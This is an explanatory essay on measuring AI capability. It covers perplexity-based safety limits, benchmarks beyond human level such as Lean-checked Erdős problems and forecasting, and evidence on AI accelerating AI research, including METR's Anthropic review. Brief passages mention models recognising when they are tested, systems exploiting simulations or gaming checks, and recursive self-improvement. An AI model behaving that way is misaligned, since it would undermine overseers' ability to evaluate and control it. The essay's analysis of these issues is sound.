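A falling loss shows that prediction has improved overall, but not which predictions improved. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a codebase depend on difficult reasoning, and a model typically gives the correct token a probability of 5% in those places. If that probability rises to 37%, the loss falls by 0.02. The loss would fall by the same amount if the model got no better at difficult reasoning but the probability it gave each of the other tokens rose by about 2%, say from 46% to 47%. The first change could matter enormously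 to programmers, but few of them would notice the second.

Ten months before Pachocki's proposal, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind described an extreme case of this problem in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*. They proved that if a model of a common type confidently and correctly copies some arbitrarily long string of zeros and ones, it must copy other long strings wrongly with almost the same loss. For example, it might copy 999 zeros almost perfectly but give the correct final digit, a one, a probability of only 0.1%. The loss on that digit is 6.9, but the average over the string is about 0.007.

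They found the expected pattern in a small model they had trained to copy strings, and a noisier version of it in Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings got longer, the models became less likely to copy the changed string correctly, while the two losses converged. The proof shows that such failures exist, but it doesn't show that they are common in OpenAI's code.

Confidence causes a separate problem. Veličković and colleagues consider a model that chooses between two answers with the same confidence c every time and is right a share a of the time. Its loss is

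L = −a · ln c − (1 − a) · ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence has a loss of 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time with 98% confidence has a loss of 0.60, so its loss is worse even though it makes fewer mistakes. At that confidence, the second model would need to be right about 88% of the time to match the first model's loss. In experiments on a simple counting task, these reversals occurred mainly on test data that differed from the training data.

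The abilities in OpenAI's table show the same limitation on a larger scale. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki agrees that this wasn't at all clear in advance. He expects transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

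The thresholds are also less exact than they look in the table. OpenAI can test only the models it builds, so an ability first seen at 0.76 may have become possible anywhere between the previous model's value and 0.76. Pachocki recalls that solutions to long-standing problems arrived one after another in a single Slack thread after the upgrade. Mowshowitz doesn't doubt this account but questions whether the lower loss caused the jump, since almost everything about AI models improves over time.

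This dispute is older than the current models. A commenter quoted in the forum discussion *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* insists that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. People cared that GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples, which they couldn't have predicted from a perplexity score.

A low loss on code doesn't even guarantee a lead in programming. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, finance and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but was bad at software engineering, although its base model predicts OpenAI's code far better than GPT-5.2's did. The benchmark averages only 19 tasks per field, and Astra's rivals may predict code even better. Still, the result is what we would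 expect if later training and tools can leave a model with a large weakness in the same field where OpenAI measures its loss.

### Limits based on the loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggests that a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, could be a sufficient advance. Further limits would follow. He thinks this is urgent because AI could discover major improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for monitoring research to keep up. He also expects current methods of checking a model's goals to keep getting less reliable, and models to get better at recognising when they are being tested.

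In a separate position statement, OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and says there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. But an IQ score places a person within a population, and OpenAI's series has no human baseline, so a log-perplexity of 0.70 doesn't show whether a model is below the best human experts or far beyond them. Measuring how well programmers predict the next token wouldn't provide a very useful baseline, because that isn't what makes someone good at programming.

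Pachocki's proposal sets no first limit and no date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites Reuters' observation that the proposal also doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it, or who would verify it.

A limit on loss would also encourage developers to spend more on reinforcement learning, because the measure doesn't register the capabilities this adds. Judging by OpenAI's chart, an agreement in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's loss would have allowed almost everything the company released up to GPT-5.2, including its first reasoning models. A developer could also raise its measured loss by leaving certain kinds of code out of pretraining and adding them later. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's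 proposal would have to detect both strategies, so the proposal would rely heavily on the capability tests that he expects to become outdated quickly.

Even so, a limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, isn't sure that perplexity is the right metric for slowing development, but considers it much better than computing power alone. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, and a limit on the amount of it would miss those gains. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, calls perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around, and hopes other companies will publish theirs. (Both comments appear in Mowshowitz's newsletter.)

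Microsoft is the only other developer known to have published a figure. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to do the same, and says that comparisons between companies can wait because the change from one model to the next within a company matters most at first. Anthropic has said that it prefers tests of capabilities, though according to Mowshowitz it hasn't named a specific alternative. It may also be unable to respond for now, because it recently went public and faces legal restrictions on what it can say until 14 December.

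## Measuring performance beyond the best humans

Log-perplexity can keep falling past any human level, but without a human baseline nobody can tell where that level is. Most other tests compare a system with people, and they stop working once the system is better than the people who wrote the answers.

Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* explains why scoring a system against expert judgments can fail once the system surpasses the experts. To test a system that diagnoses illness, evaluators collect cases that experts have judged and count how often the system agrees with them. As long as the system is worse than the experts, more agreement means better diagnosis. Once it is better, some of its disagreements correct the experts' errors, but the evaluators count them as mistakes.

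When experts' judgments are the answer key, a model that outperforms the experts can score lower than one that copies them. Suppose radiologists read scans from 1,000 people and find cancer in 50, and another 10 people have tumours that no radiologist can see. Measured against the radiologists' readings, a model that finds all 60 cancers scores 99%, while a model that copies the radiologists scores 100%. A third model, which finds the 50 visible cancers but wrongly flags 10 healthy people, also scores 99%, even though it is the worst of the three.

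Even with a correct answer key, a test can't show who is better if the best people and the best models all get every question right. Clipping scores at the edge of the human range similarly hides any differences beyond it. Researchers have several ways around these problems, but each works only for certain kinds of task.

### Contests between systems

Human experts began to lose the ability to grade chess programs decades ago. As Manheim describes, grandmasters in 1970 could have graded a program's moves, and their grades would have ranked programs well for many years. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won, and a decade later their grades would have been meaningless.

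The solution was to let programs play each other. The Elo system gives each player a rating R and predicts A's average score against B, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score 76%, and one rated 400 points above is expected to score 91%. After each game, the ratings shift towards the actual result. This method works even if nobody knows the best move. According to Manheim, we know from such contests that chess programs became far better than the best grandmasters only about a decade after Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997.

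However, a rating gap measures only the odds of winning, which are a poor measure of ability (see the section on capability indices). Once a program wins every game against a person, the results also set no upper limit on the gap. A hundred straight wins show with 95% confidence that the gap is at least about 600 points, and a thousand raise that minimum to about 1,000, even though neither player has changed.

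Draws cause the opposite problem between top programs. If the stronger of two programs wins 2% of their games and the rest are draws, it scores 51%, a rating gap of only 7 points. To separate such programs, tournament organisers start games from positions where one side already has an advantage. If the stronger program then wins 30% of games, draws 60% and loses 10%, the gap is 70 points. The gap between the same two programs is now ten times as large, so it depends on the starting positions as well as on the players.

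Contests also need rules that decide who wins. Evaluators can turn essays or business plans into contests by asking people which of two they prefer, and then calculate Elo ratings from the answers. But this makes the results depend on human judgment again, and a system could gain points by being persuasive instead of right.

### Problems with solutions that a computer can check

Checking a mathematical proof can be much easier than finding one. A computer can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Evaluators don't need to know the answer beforehand, so they can test AI on problems that nobody has solved.

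*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) measures performance beyond the best humans by testing models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 that were still open in August 2026, looking for problems whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. To solve one, a model must prove or disprove it in Lean, without internet access or human help.

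Epoch AI, which publishes the benchmark, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems (3%). GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra's whole run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider modest for an important open problem.

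The researchers then gave Astra further attempts, often with more money. These don't count towards its score, but they show how much results vary:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

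Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed. Bloom had picked all of the problems as hard, yet Astra solved two of them every time and never solved most of the others, so its ability is uneven even within this narrow part of mathematics.

Problem 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest of Erdős's problems that was still open. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers can't fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Powers of two give a fraction of ½, and the best construction people had found gives about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that, for any fraction, some very large sets have a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

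A result like this is strong evidence of ability beyond what people had achieved, but it is harder to say how far beyond. A problem may remain unsolved because it is too difficult for people or because nobody has tried the right small change to a known method. Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved earlier were obscure and needed only straightforward modifications of known techniques. Bloom chose well-studied problems to reduce the chance of this, though he can't rule it out.

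The score may also understate what models can do, because they have to write the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives an extreme example. When an OpenAI model settled a famous Erdős problem about distances between points, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's library didn't contain.

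Open problems also become less useful as tests once they are solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a single OpenAI release. Later models' training data may include those proofs. Epoch can compare models on the problems that were still open at their training cutoffs, but this set will shrink as AI improves.

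*SqueezeBench* (Manrique, Xia and Szeider, 2026) scores models on improving the known bounds on an answer instead of finding the answer itself. One of its ten problems concerns Golomb rulers, which have marks at whole-number positions and never measure the same distance twice. The shortest ruler with four marks has length 6, with marks at 0, 1, 4 and 6. For 28 marks, the benchmark's proven bounds on the shortest length are 536 and 585. A model scores by proving a bound that is better for at least one number of marks and worse for none. That bound then becomes the record the next model has to beat.

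The gap between the two bounds, here 49, measures how far the bounds are from settling the answer, regardless of what people have achieved. Agents using Claude Opus 5 improved all 20 records, and agents using two newer models then improved 19 of them again. But for eight of the ten problems, at least one record still falls short of the best bound mathematicians have published, so models are mostly still catching up. The benchmark could also stop distinguishing between systems if none of them can improve a record.

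### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

The largest body of evidence for superhuman mathematics comes from 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, not from a benchmark. OpenAI published them on 6 October 2026, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists claimed results on several famous problems, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science.

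OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with noticing the error, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that it found the problem in an internal audit.

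As of 29 November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, the same share as in October. The rest depend on human checking, which is slow. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. He found only seven relevant, and only one had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

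The release is also hard to turn into a success rate. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Dividing 372 families by 4,000 gives about 9%, but a family isn't the same as a problem, and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the model does equally well across mathematics or has large gaps that the release doesn't show.

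Lean can confirm that a proof exists, but it can't confirm that the published paper explains that same proof. OpenAI's September solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, came with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

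A valid proof also doesn't show where its ideas came from. Two mathematicians working on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, the result would be weaker evidence of what the model can do alone.

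Humans also need to check whether a result is new. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Bloom corrected them. His website listed the problems as "open" only because he didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature.

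Better documentation can answer some of these doubts. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* provided a Lean proof of each result, estimated that finding all ten cost roughly $2,000, and disclosed that people had helped the model turn its arguments into manuscripts. Ten results with complete formal proofs are in some ways better evidence than hundreds that mathematicians are still checking, though the larger release would show far greater breadth if most of its results held up.

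### Outcomes that arrive later

Some tests can be scored against later events, so nobody needs to know the answers when the test is given. In a forecasting tournament, entrants give probabilities for future events, and the organisers score them when the outcomes are known. A common rule is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Given enough questions, a forecaster who is better than every expert will get a lower average score than all of them, so the rule can measure performance beyond the best humans.

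The main limitation is the number of questions needed. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time. A system that always says 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21, while an expert who says 60% has one of 0.22, which is slightly worse. Luck moves the score on each question far more than this, so it would take about 340 independent questions for the difference to reach twice its standard error. That is feasible for events that resolve within weeks. For questions about the next decade, evaluators would have to wait ten years, and many of the outcomes would depend on one another.

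Laboratory experiments work in a similar way. In CASP, the contest in which AlphaFold showed its strength, entrants predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Predictions are scored against those measurements, so a prediction can be right even if every biologist would have disagreed. The test is limited by the accuracy and cost of the measurements. It also works better for questions with measurable answers than for the choice of which questions to study.

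In many fields, the outcome is visible only if someone acts on the system's advice. Manheim notes that if a model spots a cancer no doctor can see, the patient's later diagnosis could prove it right, provided someone checks. Treatment advice is harder to check. If a model recommends a drug that doctors think is wrong for the patient, they will probably refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked. A randomised trial could test the drug, but doctors would have to follow advice they think is mistaken.

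The way people use a system can also hide how good it is. Manheim says driverless cars already have fewer accidents than human drivers. But they have to obey the speed limit, so their accident record doesn't show whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

### Consistency checks

Even when nobody knows the right answers, evaluators can test a superhuman system by checking whether its answers contradict each other. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this method and reports failures in three systems. A chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 made forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, which can't happen. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

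Such checks can also show the minimum size of a system's errors. Suppose a system gives a 60% chance that a candidate will win an election and a 60% chance that she won't. The true probabilities add up to 100%, so the system's two errors must add up to at least 20 points, whoever wins. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) measures contradictions by how much a trader could earn from them. The trader could sell this system two tickets for 60 cents each, one that pays $1 if the candidate wins and one that pays $1 if she doesn't, and make 20 cents either way. In the paper's experiments, more consistent forecasters also tended to have better Brier scores, so a consistency score can give an indication of accuracy years before the events.

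However, consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A system that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question passes this check perfectly, but its answers give no information about which outcomes are more likely. If developers trained a system to pass the checks, its consistency might improve without its forecasts becoming more accurate.

Failing a check doesn't show that a system is worse than people either. Fluri and colleagues found contradictions in a superhuman chess engine, and people contradict themselves too. The checks are most useful for finding particular mistakes in a system whose answers experts can no longer correct.

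### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter's formal measure, whose formula appears in the first section, adds up an agent's expected rewards over every computable task, weighting each task by 2^(−K), where K is the length of the task's shortest program. Neither people nor their answers appear in the formula, so it applies to any agent, however capable.

Nobody can calculate the result, because the sum has infinitely many terms and even a single weight requires K. The length of any program that generates a task is an upper bound on K. To confirm that no shorter program generates the task, you would have to rule out every one, including those still running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine whether a program will ever finish.

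The weights also depend on the programming language in which you write the tasks, which is how Leike and Hutter could reorder agents by changing the reference computer. Suppose task X takes 10 bits to describe and task Y takes 20. An agent that gets full reward on X and none on Y scores 2⁻¹⁰, or 1,024 times as much as an agent with the opposite results. In another language, Y might take 10 bits and X 20, and the second agent would be ahead by the same factor. A task's description lengths in two languages can differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. But if that program takes 100 bits, the task's weight could change by a factor of about 10³⁰.

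The choice of language matters especially for uneven systems. An agent that is better at everything scores higher in any language, but the ranking of two agents with different strengths can depend on which language is used. The measure also gives complex tasks very little weight. A task that takes 1,000 bits more to describe than a simple game has about 10⁻³⁰¹ of its weight, so outperforming every human at running a company would barely change an agent's score. A practical version would have to sample a limited number of tasks, in one language, with a limit on running time, and whoever chose these would again be deciding what counts as intelligence.

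### Judgment, strategy and management

The methods that work best need a winner, a proof or a quick outcome. Largely the same conditions make an ability easy to train by reinforcement learning, so AI is likely to pass human level first in fields where researchers can show that it has. The lack of similar results in strategy or management could mean that AI is weaker there, or that nobody has a test that could show superhuman ability.

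Even in mathematics, the evidence covers only part of what researchers do. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems but not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas, the intermediate results of a proof, "is often much more difficult than proving them". A model could solve all 68 problems in the benchmark and still be poor at judging which problems are worth studying.

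OpenAI's manuscripts give a few hints about this kind of judgment. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because the questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and they doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't respond to Scientific American on this point, Infobae reports. If the mathematicians are right, the model can find questions that surprise specialists, though it may take years to learn whether those questions were worth asking. The writing is less impressive. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI junk, and Information Age's contributor describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of a paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was more positive, and found that the papers he looked at were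 better at citing other mathematicians.

Complaints like these are possible because the writing is still worse than a good mathematician's. Experts can also often recognise a plan better than any they would have come up with, so human judgment remains useful somewhat above human ability. Beyond that, experts may mistake a brilliant plan for a bad one, like the doctors who reject an unfamiliar treatment.

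Outcomes are a better guide than opinions, but they accumulate slowly in management. Suppose the best human executives get half of their major decisions right and an AI system gets 60% right. Telling them apart by the same standard as in the forecasting example would take about 200 decisions by each, or 40 years of work at five major decisions a year. Running many companies in parallel would be faster, and simulated companies would be faster still, but a system could learn to exploit the simulation without getting better at running a real business.

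An easier approach would be to ask the system to predict the results of each recommendation. If it advises a company to enter a new market, it could give probabilities for first-year sales, a competitor's response and the loss of key staff. One decision would produce a dozen forecasts, most of which could be checked within a year or two, and executives could make the same forecasts for comparison. This would test whether the system understands the company's situation better than the executives do, which is a large part of strategy. It would provide much less evidence about whether the system chose the right goal or could persuade people to carry out the plan.

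## How much of AI research AI can do

A system with poor strategic judgment might not keep that weakness for long if it is good at AI research, because it could help its developers find the cause and train a better successor. Few other abilities help fix weaknesses elsewhere. For example, becoming superhuman at chess doesn't make a model better at anything else. AI research may therefore matter more than any other ability, and developers have begun to publish measures of how much of it their models do.

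### The intelligence explosion argument

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of the argument in 1965. He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, far better than any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so it could design even better machines, and Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky later extended the argument and popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" for the process.

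The conclusion needs at least four premises:

1. AI becomes better than people at AI research.
2. It can use this ability to build a successor that is better still at AI research.
3. Each improvement helps researchers find the next one by more than the next one gets harder to find.
4. Nothing that AI can't speed up, such as the supply of computer chips, holds back the rest.

Good's reasoning supports the second premise but leaves out the third and fourth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses economic models to show that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or one step becomes a bottleneck. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research.

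The first premise is also stronger than necessary. A system can speed up the development of its successor without outperforming people at everything, or even doing all of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the automation of research from *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Either could happen without the other. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case where capabilities go to infinity in finite time.

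### What AI developers report

Anthropic has an index that measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put this share at less than 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. The company notes that it used its own models to rate the work.

The index measures the share of work that Claude leads, not the speed of research. Suppose a team does 100 units of work, then lets Claude lead another 35 units of experiments that nobody would have bothered to run before. Claude now leads 26% of the work (35 of 135 units), although people still do 100 units and the extra experiments may be worth little.

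The amount of code engineers produce is also an imperfect measure of productivity. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

Employees also estimate their own uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their work. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers, and roughly 4 times at Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview. By October 2026, staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model put their uplift at around 12 times. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

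Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the October answers very weak evidence. Employees answered informal Slack polls with little effort, and making one person faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. METR (2026) had raised related objections in May, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research. It criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. It also pointed out that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

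OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows a lot of help, and by OpenAI's later figures, its agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. The company's next target is an AI researcher by March 2028.

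Models do better on tests with a clear goal. Cunningham and colleagues summarise recent results from Anthropic and OpenAI in which models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on the same optimisation problem, such as making training code run faster. The models often failed at complex debugging.

### A test of open-ended research

Optimisation problems leave out much of what researchers do, such as choosing a hypothesis or recognising that an approach has failed. Some developers have instead submitted AI-written papers to conferences, but peer review is unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the ones accepted.

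In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how a model trained on tables of data can detect that new data differs from what it learned. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

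The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The engineering went much better. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. The only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in their harness. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

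The agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable too, and resembled the original authors'. But the agents tested them on small datasets and gave up on the most ambitious ones within ten hours. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later raised. Over fifteen rounds of revision, an agent's own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but neither agent changed its basic approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, they saw nearly all the same failures.

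Two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers, who had already answered the questions in their own way, knew that an AI had written the submissions. Stronger models have also come out since. A harder problem is that nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress depends on research like this. If most of it comes from improving results on well-defined measures, agents that fail as independent scientists could still speed it up a great deal.

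Developers could fix the agents' poor judgment by using an AI reviewer's verdicts as rewards in training, if the model can recognise good research more reliably than it can produce it. But Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether their AI reviewers were that reliable, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

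The best outside evidence on whether AI is speeding up a developer's progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

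*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it saw. The list included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously. METR also interviewed about 15 staff members.

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

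The confidence interval doesn't cover all of the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including every developer's models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that the estimate may have fallen because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The baseline matters as much as the recent results. If Anthropic now gains 19 points a year, for example, that is 1.9 times a baseline of 10 points but only 1.4 times a baseline of 13.6.

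METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. Infobae notes that the index covers mostly tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. As with other capability indices, the claim also depends on a point representing the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale.

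METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, or 0.72, the pace without AI would be 1.18 times the old one, and AI would be making Anthropic's progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Staff told METR that most of this help comes from AI assisting people rather than from AI working autonomously.

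Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz infers from this that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are very unsure how to combine it. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions match his own. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

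### Unreleased models and outside access

METR's result depends partly on models that the public can't use. According to Infobae, METR's figure is higher than the 1.7-times acceleration Anthropic had reported in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes these newer models. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Mowshowitz says that without these models, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Kinniment and colleagues also examined abilities relevant to AI research in their November update for METR, but they evaluated only public models.

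A growing delay between training and release can also make progress look slower than it is. Suppose a developer releases its models two months after training at the start of a year and five months after training at the end, perhaps because safety testing takes longer. Over those twelve months, the public sees only nine months of progress, so the developer appears to slow down by a quarter even though its research hasn't slowed. This may be happening in 2026, when several companies have delayed or restricted releases.

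Access also lets outsiders compare a company's public statements with its internal ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

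A difference of this size matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold appeared to have been crossed.

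METR has published no comparable investigation of another developer, and a company whose results looked worse might not invite one. Anthropic also decided what METR could see and publish, although METR got most of the data it asked for.

### From automated tasks to faster progress

Arvind Narayanan, who coauthored the study by Kirgis and colleagues, points out that automating research tasks doesn't guarantee faster progress in AI. Naam looked for signs of faster progress in his September 2026 essay *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

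METR's report partly answers both of them, since it measured how fast the models improved as well as how much work AI did. OpenAI's success rates on research tasks had also risen by October. But an acceleration of 1.1 times, near the bottom of METR's estimates, would still be close to Naam's view.

Simple arithmetic shows why a lot of automation can produce only a little acceleration. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80% of the work fifty times as fast. The project now takes 20 + 80/50 = 21.6 days, so it goes about 4.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its share instantly, the other 20 days would remain, and the project could never go more than 5 times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share s of the work k times as fast,

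speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / k)

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 50 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is instant |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 2 |
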